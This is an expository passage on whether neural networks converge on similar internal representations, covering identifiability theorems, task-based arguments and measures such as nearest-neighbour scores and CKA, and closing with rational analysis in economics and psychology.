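Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case in which the task almost completely determines the representation. The world in this case is a sequence of discrete events, each observable in several forms, such as a picture or a sentence. A *contrastive learner* receives pairs of observations, some that occurred close together in time and others drawn independently. It represents each observation *a* as a vector *f(a)* and must judge which kind of pair it has received from the inner product *f(a)·f(b)*, the sum of the products of matching entries.

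The ideal score for this task is the logarithm of the odds that the pair occurred close together. Apart from an added constant, this equals the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations:

*PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]*

Here *P(a, b)* is the probability that *a* and *b* occur as a nearby pair. Suppose two observations each make up a tenth of the total. If they were unrelated, they would make up a hundredth of nearby pairs. If they actually make up a twentieth, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

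Any offset in the log odds must be the same for every observation *a*, because swapping *a* and *b* changes neither the inner product nor the PMI. If the world is smooth enough for inner products to reproduce the PMI exactly, an ideal learner ends up with *f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c* for some constant *c*.

The argument so far covers a single kind of observation. To compare a learner trained on pictures with one trained on sentences, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one, meaning that each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. Pictures and sentences are then two sets of names for the same events, so any two pictures co-occur as often as the matching sentences and have the same PMI. Both learners therefore arrive at the same inner products up to a constant, mainly because the assumption makes their training data statistically identical.

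The two learners' representations would have the same geometry. The squared distance between two representations is *f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b)*, and the constant *c* cancels, so the distances agree exactly. The coordinates remain undetermined, because rotating a whole representation changes them but preserves every distance. The derivation also does not constrain the earlier layers or how a network computes *f*. It does not require the networks to be minimal, because the learner's score is an inner product of representations, so training acts directly on the geometry.

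Real observations are rarely one-to-one. If photographs of a terrier and a greyhound are both captioned "a dog", a learner with only the captions must represent the two events identically, while a learner with the photographs can tell them apart. Huh and colleagues accept that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They doubt that language can fully convey a solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in free speech. They suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by two sources and the capacity of each model limit how closely the representations can match.

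The result also depends on the learner's objective. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs does not need to reproduce the PMI of all its inputs. Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and expect that specialised systems may find their own shortcuts.

### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

A more general result applies to networks that assign a probability to each possible output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models of the form

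*p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))*

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *y′*. The last hidden representation *f(x)* is a list of *M* numbers, and *g(y)* is the readout's list of weights for the output *y*. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. For them, *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Suppose that two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probabilities of two outputs cancels the sum, which leaves

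*log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x)*

The left side is the same for both networks, so the right side must be too. If *M* is 1, each network's representation is a fixed multiple of the other's. If *M* is larger, we write this equation for *M* different pairs of outputs and solve for the representation. The result is *f′(x) = A·f(x)*, where *A* is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. Statisticians say the outputs *identify* the representation up to a linear transformation.

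The equations have a solution only if the *M* differences between readout weights are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and it requires at least *M* + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily have enough outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, many more than there are numbers in its representation. A classifier with two labels and 500 numbers in its last hidden layer has too few. Its outputs depend on a single weighted sum of those numbers, so everything else in the layer could differ from one network to the next. The diversity condition is a mild form of minimality because it excludes dimensions that the readout ignores.

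Even when the condition holds, it implies only a linear match between representations, which need not preserve distances. Suppose a network represents three photographs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second is the first one's nearest neighbour. Another network could multiply the first coordinate by 5 and divide the matching readout weights by 5. Its outputs would be the same, but the first photograph's nearest neighbour would now be the third. Two networks can therefore match linearly and still have a low nearest-neighbour score.

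The result's practical use is limited because separately trained networks never agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities do not imply nearly linear relations, at least when the closeness of the probabilities is measured by the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence averages *log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]* over outputs, weighted by *p(y | x)*, and then over inputs. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

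In their proof, Nielsen and colleagues construct two networks whose representations form one cluster for each label. The second network has the clusters in a different order, with its readout weights rearranged to match. For example, the truck cluster might be next to ships in one network and next to horses in the other. Both networks give the correct label the highest probability, and they differ mainly in how they rank the wrong ones. As the readout weights grow, the wrong labels become so improbable that their ranking hardly affects the KL divergence between the networks. In a simulation of such a pair, increasing the norm of each readout weight vector from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The linear similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match, never rose above 0.001.

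This is consistent with the exact result because Roeder and colleagues' proof uses the ratios of all the probabilities, however small. If one network gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat and another gives it one in a billion, the logarithms differ by 6.9, but this adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence. Removing such a difference would therefore barely lower the training loss. Nielsen and colleagues show that two networks can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have representations that no linear map relates.

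They also found a case among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers had only two numbers in the last hidden layer. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their probabilities were far from equal, and because most practical networks have many more than two dimensions in which to arrange ten clusters.

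Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between outputs, which counts differences in log-probability as much for improbable labels as for probable ones. If two networks are within *ε* of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most *2Mε*. Since the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when *ε* is below *1/(2M)*, which for 768 dimensions is about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply. In simpler artificial tasks, however, wider networks produced closer outputs and more similar representations, so larger networks may converge in ways that the bound doesn't capture. All of these results concern the last hidden layer and the readout, and no comparable theory exists yet for earlier layers.

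Rare events cause the same difficulty in machines with memory. Cifuentes constructs pairs of behaviours whose probabilities differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ, which can be arbitrarily small, but whose smallest predictive machines differ by at least 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The behaviours diverge sharply after some very improbable history, and the machines need different states to handle it. His convergence result for predictive machines therefore requires close agreement after every possible history, however rare.

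Cifuentes gets a more robust result for *linear* machines, which hold their state as a list of numbers and update it by multiplying by a fixed table of numbers. The smallest linear machine for a behaviour is unique up to an invertible linear transformation, as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. When a finite list is enough to produce the behaviour, a small enough change in behaviour changes the smallest machine by a proportionally small amount. This result covers only the smallest machines, and he found no bound that works for all the larger ones.

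### What a competent agent must distinguish

The argument from many tasks can be made exact if it concerns only the information a system must hold. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) considers a system that receives noisy observations of a hidden point with *D* coordinates. Straight boundaries divide the space, and for each one the system must report the probability that the point lies on a particular side. A probability near 0.5 means that the system's best estimate of the point is close to the boundary, and one near 1 means it is well to that side. Each probability therefore gives the estimate's distance from a boundary, and *D* boundaries in independent directions are enough to locate the estimate.

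Any system that reports the correct probabilities must therefore encode the best estimate of the point's position. If the readout applies a standard S-shaped function to weighted sums, a linear formula can approximately recover the estimate from the system's internal state. The noise is essential because without it every correct report would be 0 or 1 and would contain no information about distance from the boundaries. The theorem requires correct probabilities and boundaries that are straight in the hidden space, but it does not require a minimal system, so a system that meets its conditions can also represent other things.

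Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do well only on average. He analyses choices between two bets. If one bet succeeds with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, an agent that chooses the worse bet a fraction *w* of the time succeeds with probability 0.75 − 0.5*w*. Its *regret*, the proportion by which it falls short of the best possible result, is 0.5*w*/0.75, or two thirds of *w*. An agent with a regret of 0.02 therefore chooses the worse bet 3 percent of the time.

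This limits what the agent can forget. If two histories call for opposite bets but lead to the same memory state, the agent will bet the same way after both and will often be wrong after one of them. To keep its regret low, it must therefore have different memory states for the two histories, much as the counting machines must have different states for different remainders to report correctly. The argument applies only to distinctions that the tasks test and that make a clear difference to the odds, so an agent need not remember the colour of a door if its tasks never depend on it.

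Nayebi adds that two minimal agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks must draw the same decision-relevant distinctions "up to invertible recoding", meaning that one can translate either agent's states into the other's without loss. The agents therefore converge in content, but the translation could be extremely complicated, and their geometries could differ, as they do for the line and one-hot codes.

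In 2025, Richens and colleagues published a theorem about world models that is a useful test of how much such results imply about internal structure. A *world model* here is a set of transition probabilities, which give how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does for each goal and situation. As Nayebi describes the result, if an agent observes its environment fully and is competent at a wide enough range of goals, one can recover the transition probabilities from its policy.

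Nayebi proves a version for average performance, which shows how the recovery works. Suppose we want to know how often opening a certain valve fills a tank. We give the agent a series of goals, each with a different threshold *k*. For each goal, the agent must commit to the tank filling either at most *k* times in 100 attempts or more than *k* times, and then carry out the attempts. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than *k*" for every threshold from 0 to 29 and "at most *k*" from 30 upwards. Nayebi's formula takes the number of "more than" choices, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 29.5/100 = 0.295. The error shrinks as the number of attempts grows and as the agent's regret falls.

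This procedure recovers the model from the agent's choices alone, so two agents with the same policy yield the same model whatever their internal structure. One of them could be a table that lists the right move for every goal and situation. None of the table's entries would be a transition probability, but an observer could still calculate all the transition probabilities from the agent's first moves. The theorem shows that any agent with this policy must contain enough information to determine these probabilities, but not that the agent has a component that simulates the environment, or that two agents would store the information in similar ways.

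The theorem is closer to predictive irrelevance than to representational convergence. Someone who knows the environment and the goals can predict a competent agent's bets, and the recovery procedure reverses this inference, going from the bets to the environment.

Such tables would be very large. With 100 states, 4 actions and 100 attempts, there are 100 × 4 × 100 × 101 = 4,040,000 goals of this kind for each starting state, but only 40,000 transition probabilities. An agent with limited memory would do much better to store the probabilities and work out its bets from them. This is a good reason to expect real agents to contain something like a model. But it depends on the agent's limited size and how it learned, and these are extra assumptions about its internals that don't follow from competence alone.

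### Are trained networks minimal?

Yamins and Nayebi try to derive much more detailed convergence from minimality. They distinguish two kinds of alignment between networks. In *weak* alignment, a linear map, possibly with an added constant, turns one network's activity in a layer into the other's. In *strong* alignment, individual units match, apart from their order and scale. Weak alignment doesn't imply that individual units match, because it normally permits any rotation.

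Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment between two networks in two adjacent layers can force strong alignment in the earlier layer. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has a bend in its output where its input crosses zero. A linear map between the networks cannot remove the bend or move it to other inputs, so if both layers are linearly related, a bend in one network must have a counterpart in the other. This applies to "used" units, meaning those for which the task's inputs reach both sides of the bend and the next layer receives the result.

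They measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the fewest units in a layer that a network of the given architecture can use and still reach a given loss. If the layer has *d* units, at least a fraction *m/d* of them must match units in the other network. For example, if a task requires 600 of a layer's 800 units, at least 75 percent must match.

This still assumes weak alignment, so a further theorem derives it layer by layer, working backwards from two networks that are linearly related at their final layer. If every layer is *minimal*, which roughly means that no unit's function is redundant given the others, then alignment at one layer implies strong alignment at the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights, but training does not sample that space evenly, and whether it tends to find the exceptions is an open question.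 In transformers, the theory predicts matching components within the attention steps and the ordinary layers, but not matching units in the running sum that carries information between them.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for hard tasks, good performance alone forces even individual units to match. That seems too strong, because zippering needs a linear relation at the final layer. Networks that give exactly equal probabilities would have one, but Nielsen and colleagues have shown that networks with nearly equal probabilities may not. Errors can also grow from the final layer back to the earlier ones. In the approximate version of the theorem, each layer multiplies the error by a constant. If that constant were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by more than a million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the final layers matched almost perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi have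 not yet calculated the constants for real networks.

The other requirement is that the networks be minimal. Large networks have far more adjustable numbers than they seem to need, which suggests that they aren't minimal. Yamins and Nayebi reply that their theory concerns the number of units in a layer, not the number of adjustable numbers. A typical image transformer has 768 numbers in its main representation and 3,072 units in its wider layers, which is modest for a network that must recognise so many kinds of object. They add that larger language models keep reaching lower losses when data and computing power grow with them, so the extra capacity must be useful. They expect *m/d* to be moderate or high in practice, but acknowledge that nobody has measured it properly.

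This reply is reasonable, but lower losses show only that additional units help overall, not that a trained network lacks redundant ones. The three-unit network for |*x*| uses all its units, although two would be enough. The modular-addition networks give some direct evidence of redundancy, since some use every available frequency while others succeed with only a few. Their architectures differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, and a supporter of contravariance could also argue that modular addition is too easy a task to test the principle.

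Researchers could estimate *m* by retraining a network with fewer and fewer units in one layer until its loss rises. If a layer of 3,072 units could shrink to 300 without raising the loss, *m* would be at most 300, and the theorem would guarantee matches for no more than about 10 percent of the original units. The remaining units might still match, but the difficulty of the task would not explain why.

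## What do similarity measurements between networks show?

Researchers compare the representations that two networks produce for the same inputs, because theory alone does not settle how alike trained networks are inside. Each representation is a list of numbers, but researchers cannot compare the lists entry by entry. One network may produce 768 numbers for a photograph and another 4,096, and even if the lists are equally long, the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Most methods therefore compare how the inputs relate to one another within each network's representations.

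### Counting shared neighbours

The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* depends on which inputs lie closest to which. For each input *i*, let *N₁(i)* be the set of its *k* nearest inputs in one network and *N₂(i)* the same set in the other. With *n* inputs, the score is

*m = (1/n) · Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k*

where the sum runs over all inputs and the bars count the members that the two sets have in common. The score is 1 if every input has the same *k* neighbours in both networks, and 0 if no input shares any.

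Suppose two networks each represent five photographs, using a single number for each photograph, and *k* is 2. The first network groups the photographs by what they show. The second places the photograph of a wolf near those of trees, perhaps because the wolf was in a forest.

| | Terrier | Cat | Wolf | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Its two nearest | wolf, cat | wolf, terrier | terrier, cat | pine, cat | oak, cat |
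| Second network | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Its two nearest | cat, wolf | terrier, wolf | oak, pine | pine, wolf | oak, wolf |
| Share in common | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The shares add up to 3, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. This is only slightly above the chance level of 0.5. Each photograph has four possible neighbours, so a random choice of two would include half of the right ones on average. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that unrelated representations have an expected score of *k/(n − 1)*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *k* is the number of neighbours chosen for each. With 1,024 inputs and *k* = 10, the chance level is 10/1,023, or slightly less than 0.01, so a score of 0.6 would be far above chance.

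The score does not depend on the order of the *k* neighbours or on how far away they are. If the first network placed the oak and the pine at 700 and 701 instead of 7 and 8, every photograph would keep the same two neighbours and the score would still be 0.6.

### Comparing all the pairs

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, takes every pair of inputs into account. For each network, researchers subtract the average representation from each input's representation, then compute the inner product of every pair. This gives one table per network, with *n* rows and *n* columns. They multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the results, and divide by both tables' norms, so the score is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

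Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly does not change CKA, but stretching it in one direction does. Large entries count for more than small ones, so the score mostly reflects the broad layout of the inputs and may barely change when close neighbours are rearranged. When each representation is a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation. It is 0.66 for the two networks in the table, and moving the trees to 700 and 701 raises it to 0.71.

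### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, keep both fixed, and train a small connecting layer between them, which often computes only weighted sums. If the combined network performs well, A's first layers provide the information that B's last layers need.

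Huh and colleagues describe several experiments that connect one network to another. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. In 2022, Jack Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

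Stitching can succeed even when the two geometries differ. A linear connecting layer could undo the fivefold stretch in the earlier example of three photographs. A's representation may also contain much that B's layers never use. If the connecting layer is itself a capable network, it may do part of the task, so success with a complicated layer is weaker evidence than success with a simple one.

### The experiments behind the Platonic hypothesis

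Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, of which 17 were transformers and 61 were ResNets, an older design that applies the same small filters at every position in a picture. They measured competence by how many of 19 classification tasks each model solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78. They computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. Models that solved many tasks resembled one another closely, while those that solved few varied more.

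The models differed in training data as well as competence. Most of the ResNets had learned from dozens of different image collections, some synthetic, so the strong models may resemble one another partly because they learned from similar photographs. All the models also received the same pixels in the comparison. Two almost identical photographs are likely to be neighbours in nearly any network, trained or not, so some of the agreement could come from the pictures themselves.

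Comparing vision models with language models largely avoids the problem of shared pixels. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and treated each picture and its caption as the same item. If a vision model places a picture of a lighthouse near one of a harbour, the score is higher if the language model also places their captions close together. Nobody knew in advance which layers would correspond, so the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

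The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. But the highest score was only 0.16. With *k* = 10, a picture and its caption therefore shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a sign of major differences.

Part of the gap may come from what captions omit. Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and found that longer versions gave higher scores. Scores also depended on how the vision models were trained. CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, matched the language models better than other vision models did, but less well after further training on ImageNet labels.

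In a smaller study, Huh and colleagues tested the idea that representations reflect how often things occur together. They arranged colours by how often they appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged 20 colour names by how language models represent sentences containing them. Both arrangements roughly resembled the way people perceive colours. This is a useful check on the theory, though colours are a much simpler domain than the contents of Wikipedia.

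### Correcting for chance

Huh and colleagues had noticed that the trend between pictures and captions was clearer when they counted only close neighbours than when they compared all pairs. Gröger and colleagues found that the chance level of the neighbour score depends only on *k* and *n*, whereas the chance level of CKA rises with the width of the network (the number of entries in each representation).

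In a wide network, the inner product of an input's representation with itself is much larger than with any other input's. The tables of inner products for two wide networks therefore both have large numbers along the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the networks have learned. If two representations consist of *d* independent random numbers for each of *n* inputs, their CKA is about *d/(n + d)*. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real networks' representations are not random in this way, but wider networks can still score higher without being more alike.

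Depth has a similar effect. Comparing each layer of a 12-layer network with each layer of a 32-layer network gives 384 scores, and the highest is likely to be high even if the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with artificial "networks" made of random numbers. The highest CKA was larger for pairs with 128 layers than for pairs with two.

Their remedy is calibration. They shuffle the pairing of inputs at random, so that each picture gets some other picture's caption, and compute the score again. After several hundred shuffles, they find a threshold *τ* that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

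*(s − τ) / (1 − τ)*

where *s* is the original score, and any negative result counts as zero. If *τ* is 0.80, for example, an original CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25. If *τ* is 0.02, a neighbour score of 0.16 becomes 0.14, which is hardly a change. To correct for depth, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the highest score again. Calibrating the layers separately and then choosing the highest would leave some of the inflation in place.

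Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
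| Shared neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The figures for rotation come from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global measures largely disappears, but agreement about neighbours survives. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic one because networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

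A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, so "disappears" is a little strong for ordinary CKA. The version without self-similarity supports the conclusion better. Although calibration removed the trend, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures. The networks share some overall layout, but the data give little reason to think that more capable language models share more of it.

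Gröger and colleagues also argue that different networks have the same inputs as neighbours but not the same distances between them. Their evidence is that a form of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs was no better than chance, after calibration, for many pairs of models. But the narrowest setting gives two inputs at a distance of 1 a weight of *e⁻⁵⁰*, which is practically zero. The tables may then contain little except each input's similarity to itself, so the test could miss real similarities in distance.

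### Which items are related, and how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on the size of each similarity. If only one of them shows a trend, either difference could be responsible. The paper therefore measures relations and distances separately, both locally and globally.

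For global relations, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. A tree on *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For the five photographs, the first network's tree runs terrier–wolf–cat–oak–pine and the second's runs terrier–cat–wolf–oak–pine. The two trees share the wolf–cat and oak–pine links, so the score is 2/4. Random pairing would give 2/*n* on average, which is 0.4 for five inputs and about 0.002 for 1,024.

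A study by You et al. used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as the earlier studies, paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, and calibrated every score. Both the neighbour score and the tree score were significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, and both generally rose with model size. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). They conclude that agreement about relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

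The two scores are less independent than this suggests. When all distances differ, a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Two inputs share a link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so at least *n*/2 of the tree's *n* − 1 links are nearest-neighbour links. More than half of the "global" tree therefore consists of local links, and some of the correlation would arise whatever the networks had learned. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A score restricted to the links between distant groups would be a more demanding test.

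To study distances, they kept the shared links and gave each a weight of

*w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)*

where *D₁* and *D₂* are the two networks' distances for that link, after each network's distances are put on a common scale. Here *τ* sets how strict the comparison is. If one distance is 10 percent larger than the other, the weight is 0.91 for *τ* = 1, 0.39 for *τ* = 0.1 and 0.00007 for *τ* = 0.01.

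As the comparison became stricter, agreement fell at almost the same rate locally and globally. With *τ* = 1, the neighbour score kept 86 percent of its unweighted value and the tree score kept 83 percent. With *τ* = 0.1 they kept 39 and 35 percent, and with *τ* = 0.01 only 5.8 and 5.5 percent. Results were similar with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between representations, and with a distance adapted to the local shape of the data.

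Some of this fall is inevitable, because a smaller *τ* lowers the weight of any mismatch. A uniform mismatch of 10 percent would reduce the score to 39 percent at *τ* = 0.1, which is close to the observed figures. Calibration and the choice of layers make the comparison rough, but it suggests that distances for shared links often agree moderately well. You and colleagues recognise that the fall alone proves little and ask instead whether larger models agree more. They calculated rank correlations between model size and similarity within each family of models:

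| Models varied | Scale | Relations only | *τ* = 1 | *τ* = 0.1 | *τ* = 0.01 | *τ* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Local | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| Language | Global | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Vision | Local | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.623 | 0.363 |
| Vision | Global | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | 0.590 | −0.174 |

The correlation weakens significantly in every row between *τ* = 1 and the strictest setting. The strictest columns are hard to interpret because the scores are so small that noise alone would reorder the ranking. The families are also small, with three to five models each. The column for *τ* = 0.1 is more informative, since all 204 pairs were still significantly above chance. At that setting, the correlation falls by nearly half for language models but remains above 0.7 for vision models. So the evidence for convergence is robust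 only for relations, as You and colleagues say, but distances do seem to match more closely between larger vision models when the comparison is moderately strict.

Both groups also compared language models with video models, again using 1,024 items. Gröger et al. found that neighbour agreement rose clearly with the language model's capability only for the two larger sizes of a video model. You et al. tested 143 pairs and again found that relations agreed in every pair and that stricter distance requirements weakened the trend.

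These later studies check the method more than the sample, because You and colleagues reused the original Wikipedia pairs and Gröger and colleagues drew the same number from the same dataset. The size of the sample affects what the score means. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the closest 1 percent, so two networks may agree just because both put lighthouses near harbours. Among a million pictures, the ten nearest might all be lighthouses, and the networks would have to pick out the same ones to agree. A score of 0.16 therefore applies only to the sample used, and could be much lower on a larger one. Gröger and colleagues found that capability made the most difference at the finest scale they tested, *k* = 10, and that the trend flattened at *k* = 100. A larger collection would show whether capability makes even more difference at finer scales.

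### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks arrange their inputs in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their representations without knowing in advance which ones correspond. For example, two unlabelled maps might show the same three towns. If the towns are 3, 4 and 5 centimetres apart on one map and 6, 8 and 10 on the other, the shape is enough to match them. If all three distances on each map are equal, the towns can be matched in several ways, so this kind of translation needs an arrangement that is irregular as well as shared.

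Huh and colleagues expected convergence to make it possible to translate between models' representations. In 2025, Jha and colleagues did this without paired examples for text embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents whole passages. A translator with no pairs to learn from has to rely on the overall arrangement of the embeddings, so the result bears on global structure in a way that the neighbour score does not. How much it implies about distances depends on the translator. A rotation would preserve every distance, but a more flexible function could connect spaces in which the distances differ. Models that all learned from text may also be easier to match than a vision model and a language model.

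### Similar representations and performance

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, also looked for convergence, in networks they trained to predict how a simulated scene changes after an action. They used five environments, including a maze, a pushing task and a rope. Each network had a fixed vision model, which turned camera images into representations, and a six-layer transformer called the predictor, which learned to predict the next image's representation. The researchers varied the vision model across networks and kept the predictor's architecture the same.

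The researchers chose one well-performing predictor, which used the smallest version of a vision model called DINOv2, as a reference. They compared the other predictors with it during training by counting shared neighbours. Predictors with larger versions of DINOv2 were similar to the reference from the start. Those with two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to it over ten passes through the data in most environments. The predictor with a ResNet remained dissimilar throughout.

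Li and colleagues checked whether the predictors had merely inherited this similarity from their vision models, which already resembled one another. After one pass through the data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision models. After ten, they had often become more alike again, without generally moving closer to their own vision models. This is better evidence that training on a shared task produces convergence than a comparison of finished networks would be. However, similarity did not rise steadily when training continued for up to 50 passes, and the reference was itself one of the transformer-based networks.

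Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet network's separation to its architecture. Poor performance might also explain it, since this network performed worst in four of the five environments. In the fifth, the maze, it succeeded in 76 percent of trials, slightly more than the networks with the three larger versions of DINOv2, which succeeded in 72 to 74 percent although they were much more similar to the reference. The reference and the SigLIP network succeeded in every trial. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity seems partly independent of success at planning.

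None of these measurements by itself tests predictive irrelevance, because none compares a network's outputs with a prediction derived from the task. The neighbour score and CKA do not involve outputs, so they cannot detect a difference between readouts. Stitching involves performance, but it tests whether one network's layers can use another's representation. Two networks could fail this test and still give the same correct answers.

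In one experiment by Huh and colleagues, language models that matched a DINOv2 vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. But such a similarity score could at most help estimate how many questions a model will get right, not which answers it will give. Computing it also requires access to the model's representations, so it would not be a prediction from the task alone.

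## When can behaviour be predicted from the task alone?

Economists were predicting behaviour from the task alone long before anyone trained a neural network. Their simplest case is the textbook firm, whose owner wants the largest possible profit. An observer who knows what the product costs to make and how much customers will buy at each price can work out what the firm will do. Psychologists later applied the same method to memory and thinking, and computer scientists have applied it to language models.

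### A firm and a tax

Suppose a firm can sell *q* units a day at a price of 100 − *q*, and each unit costs 20 to make. Its daily profit is *(100 − q)·q − 20q*, or *80q − q²*. Profit is largest where the slope, *80 − 2q*, is zero, so the firm should make 40 units and sell them at 60 each, for a profit of 1,600. If the government adds a tax of 10 per unit, the profit becomes *70q − q²*, the best output falls to 35 and the price rises to 65. An observer can predict that customers will pay half the tax without knowing whether the owner uses calculus, hires an accountant or learns by trial and error.

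In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon calls behaviour *substantively rational* if it suits the actor's goals in the given conditions, and *procedurally rational* if it results from appropriate deliberation. As long as economists assumed substantive rationality, he writes, they had no reason to read psychology. But he thought the textbook firm was much too simple, because real firms can only guess how sales will respond to price and also have to decide what to make. He mentions a 1939 paper by R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch, which argued that businesses often set prices by just adding a fixed mark-up to their average direct cost.

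A firm that uses a mark-up rule can charge the profit-maximising price for a while. If our firm set its price at three times its unit cost, it would charge 60 before the tax, as a profit-maximiser would. After the tax it would charge 90, sell ten units and earn 600, while a profit-maximiser would earn 1,225. An observer who had seen the firm only before the tax could not have known which rule it used.

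Competitors might drive such a firm out of business, but a firm can also depart from the prediction while losing almost no profit. If the owner ignored the tax and kept making 40 units, the profit would be 1,200, only 2 percent below the maximum. An owner satisfied with 97 percent of the maximum might therefore not respond to the tax at all. Simon reports that many economists, including Milton Friedman, thought the gap between satisfactory and best was unimportant, whereas he thought it mattered a great deal. In this example the gap makes little difference to profit but is large enough to hide the whole predicted change in output.

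Markets can be easier to predict than the people who trade in them. Simon describes laboratory markets with simulated "stupid" traders. The sellers knew only the lowest price they should accept, and the buyers only the highest they should pay. These markets moved towards equilibrium almost as quickly as markets of fully rational traders. An observer who knew these limits and the rules of trading could have predicted roughly where the price would settle, even though no individual trader was well adapted to making money.

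### Anderson's account of memory

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent 15 years designing cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind's fixed mechanisms. He then proposed *rational analysis*, a method that largely ignores those mechanisms. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) describes its six steps. The researcher specifies the goals of the cognitive system, models the environment it is adapted to, and makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits. The researcher then derives the optimal behaviour from these and compares it with experimental results. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

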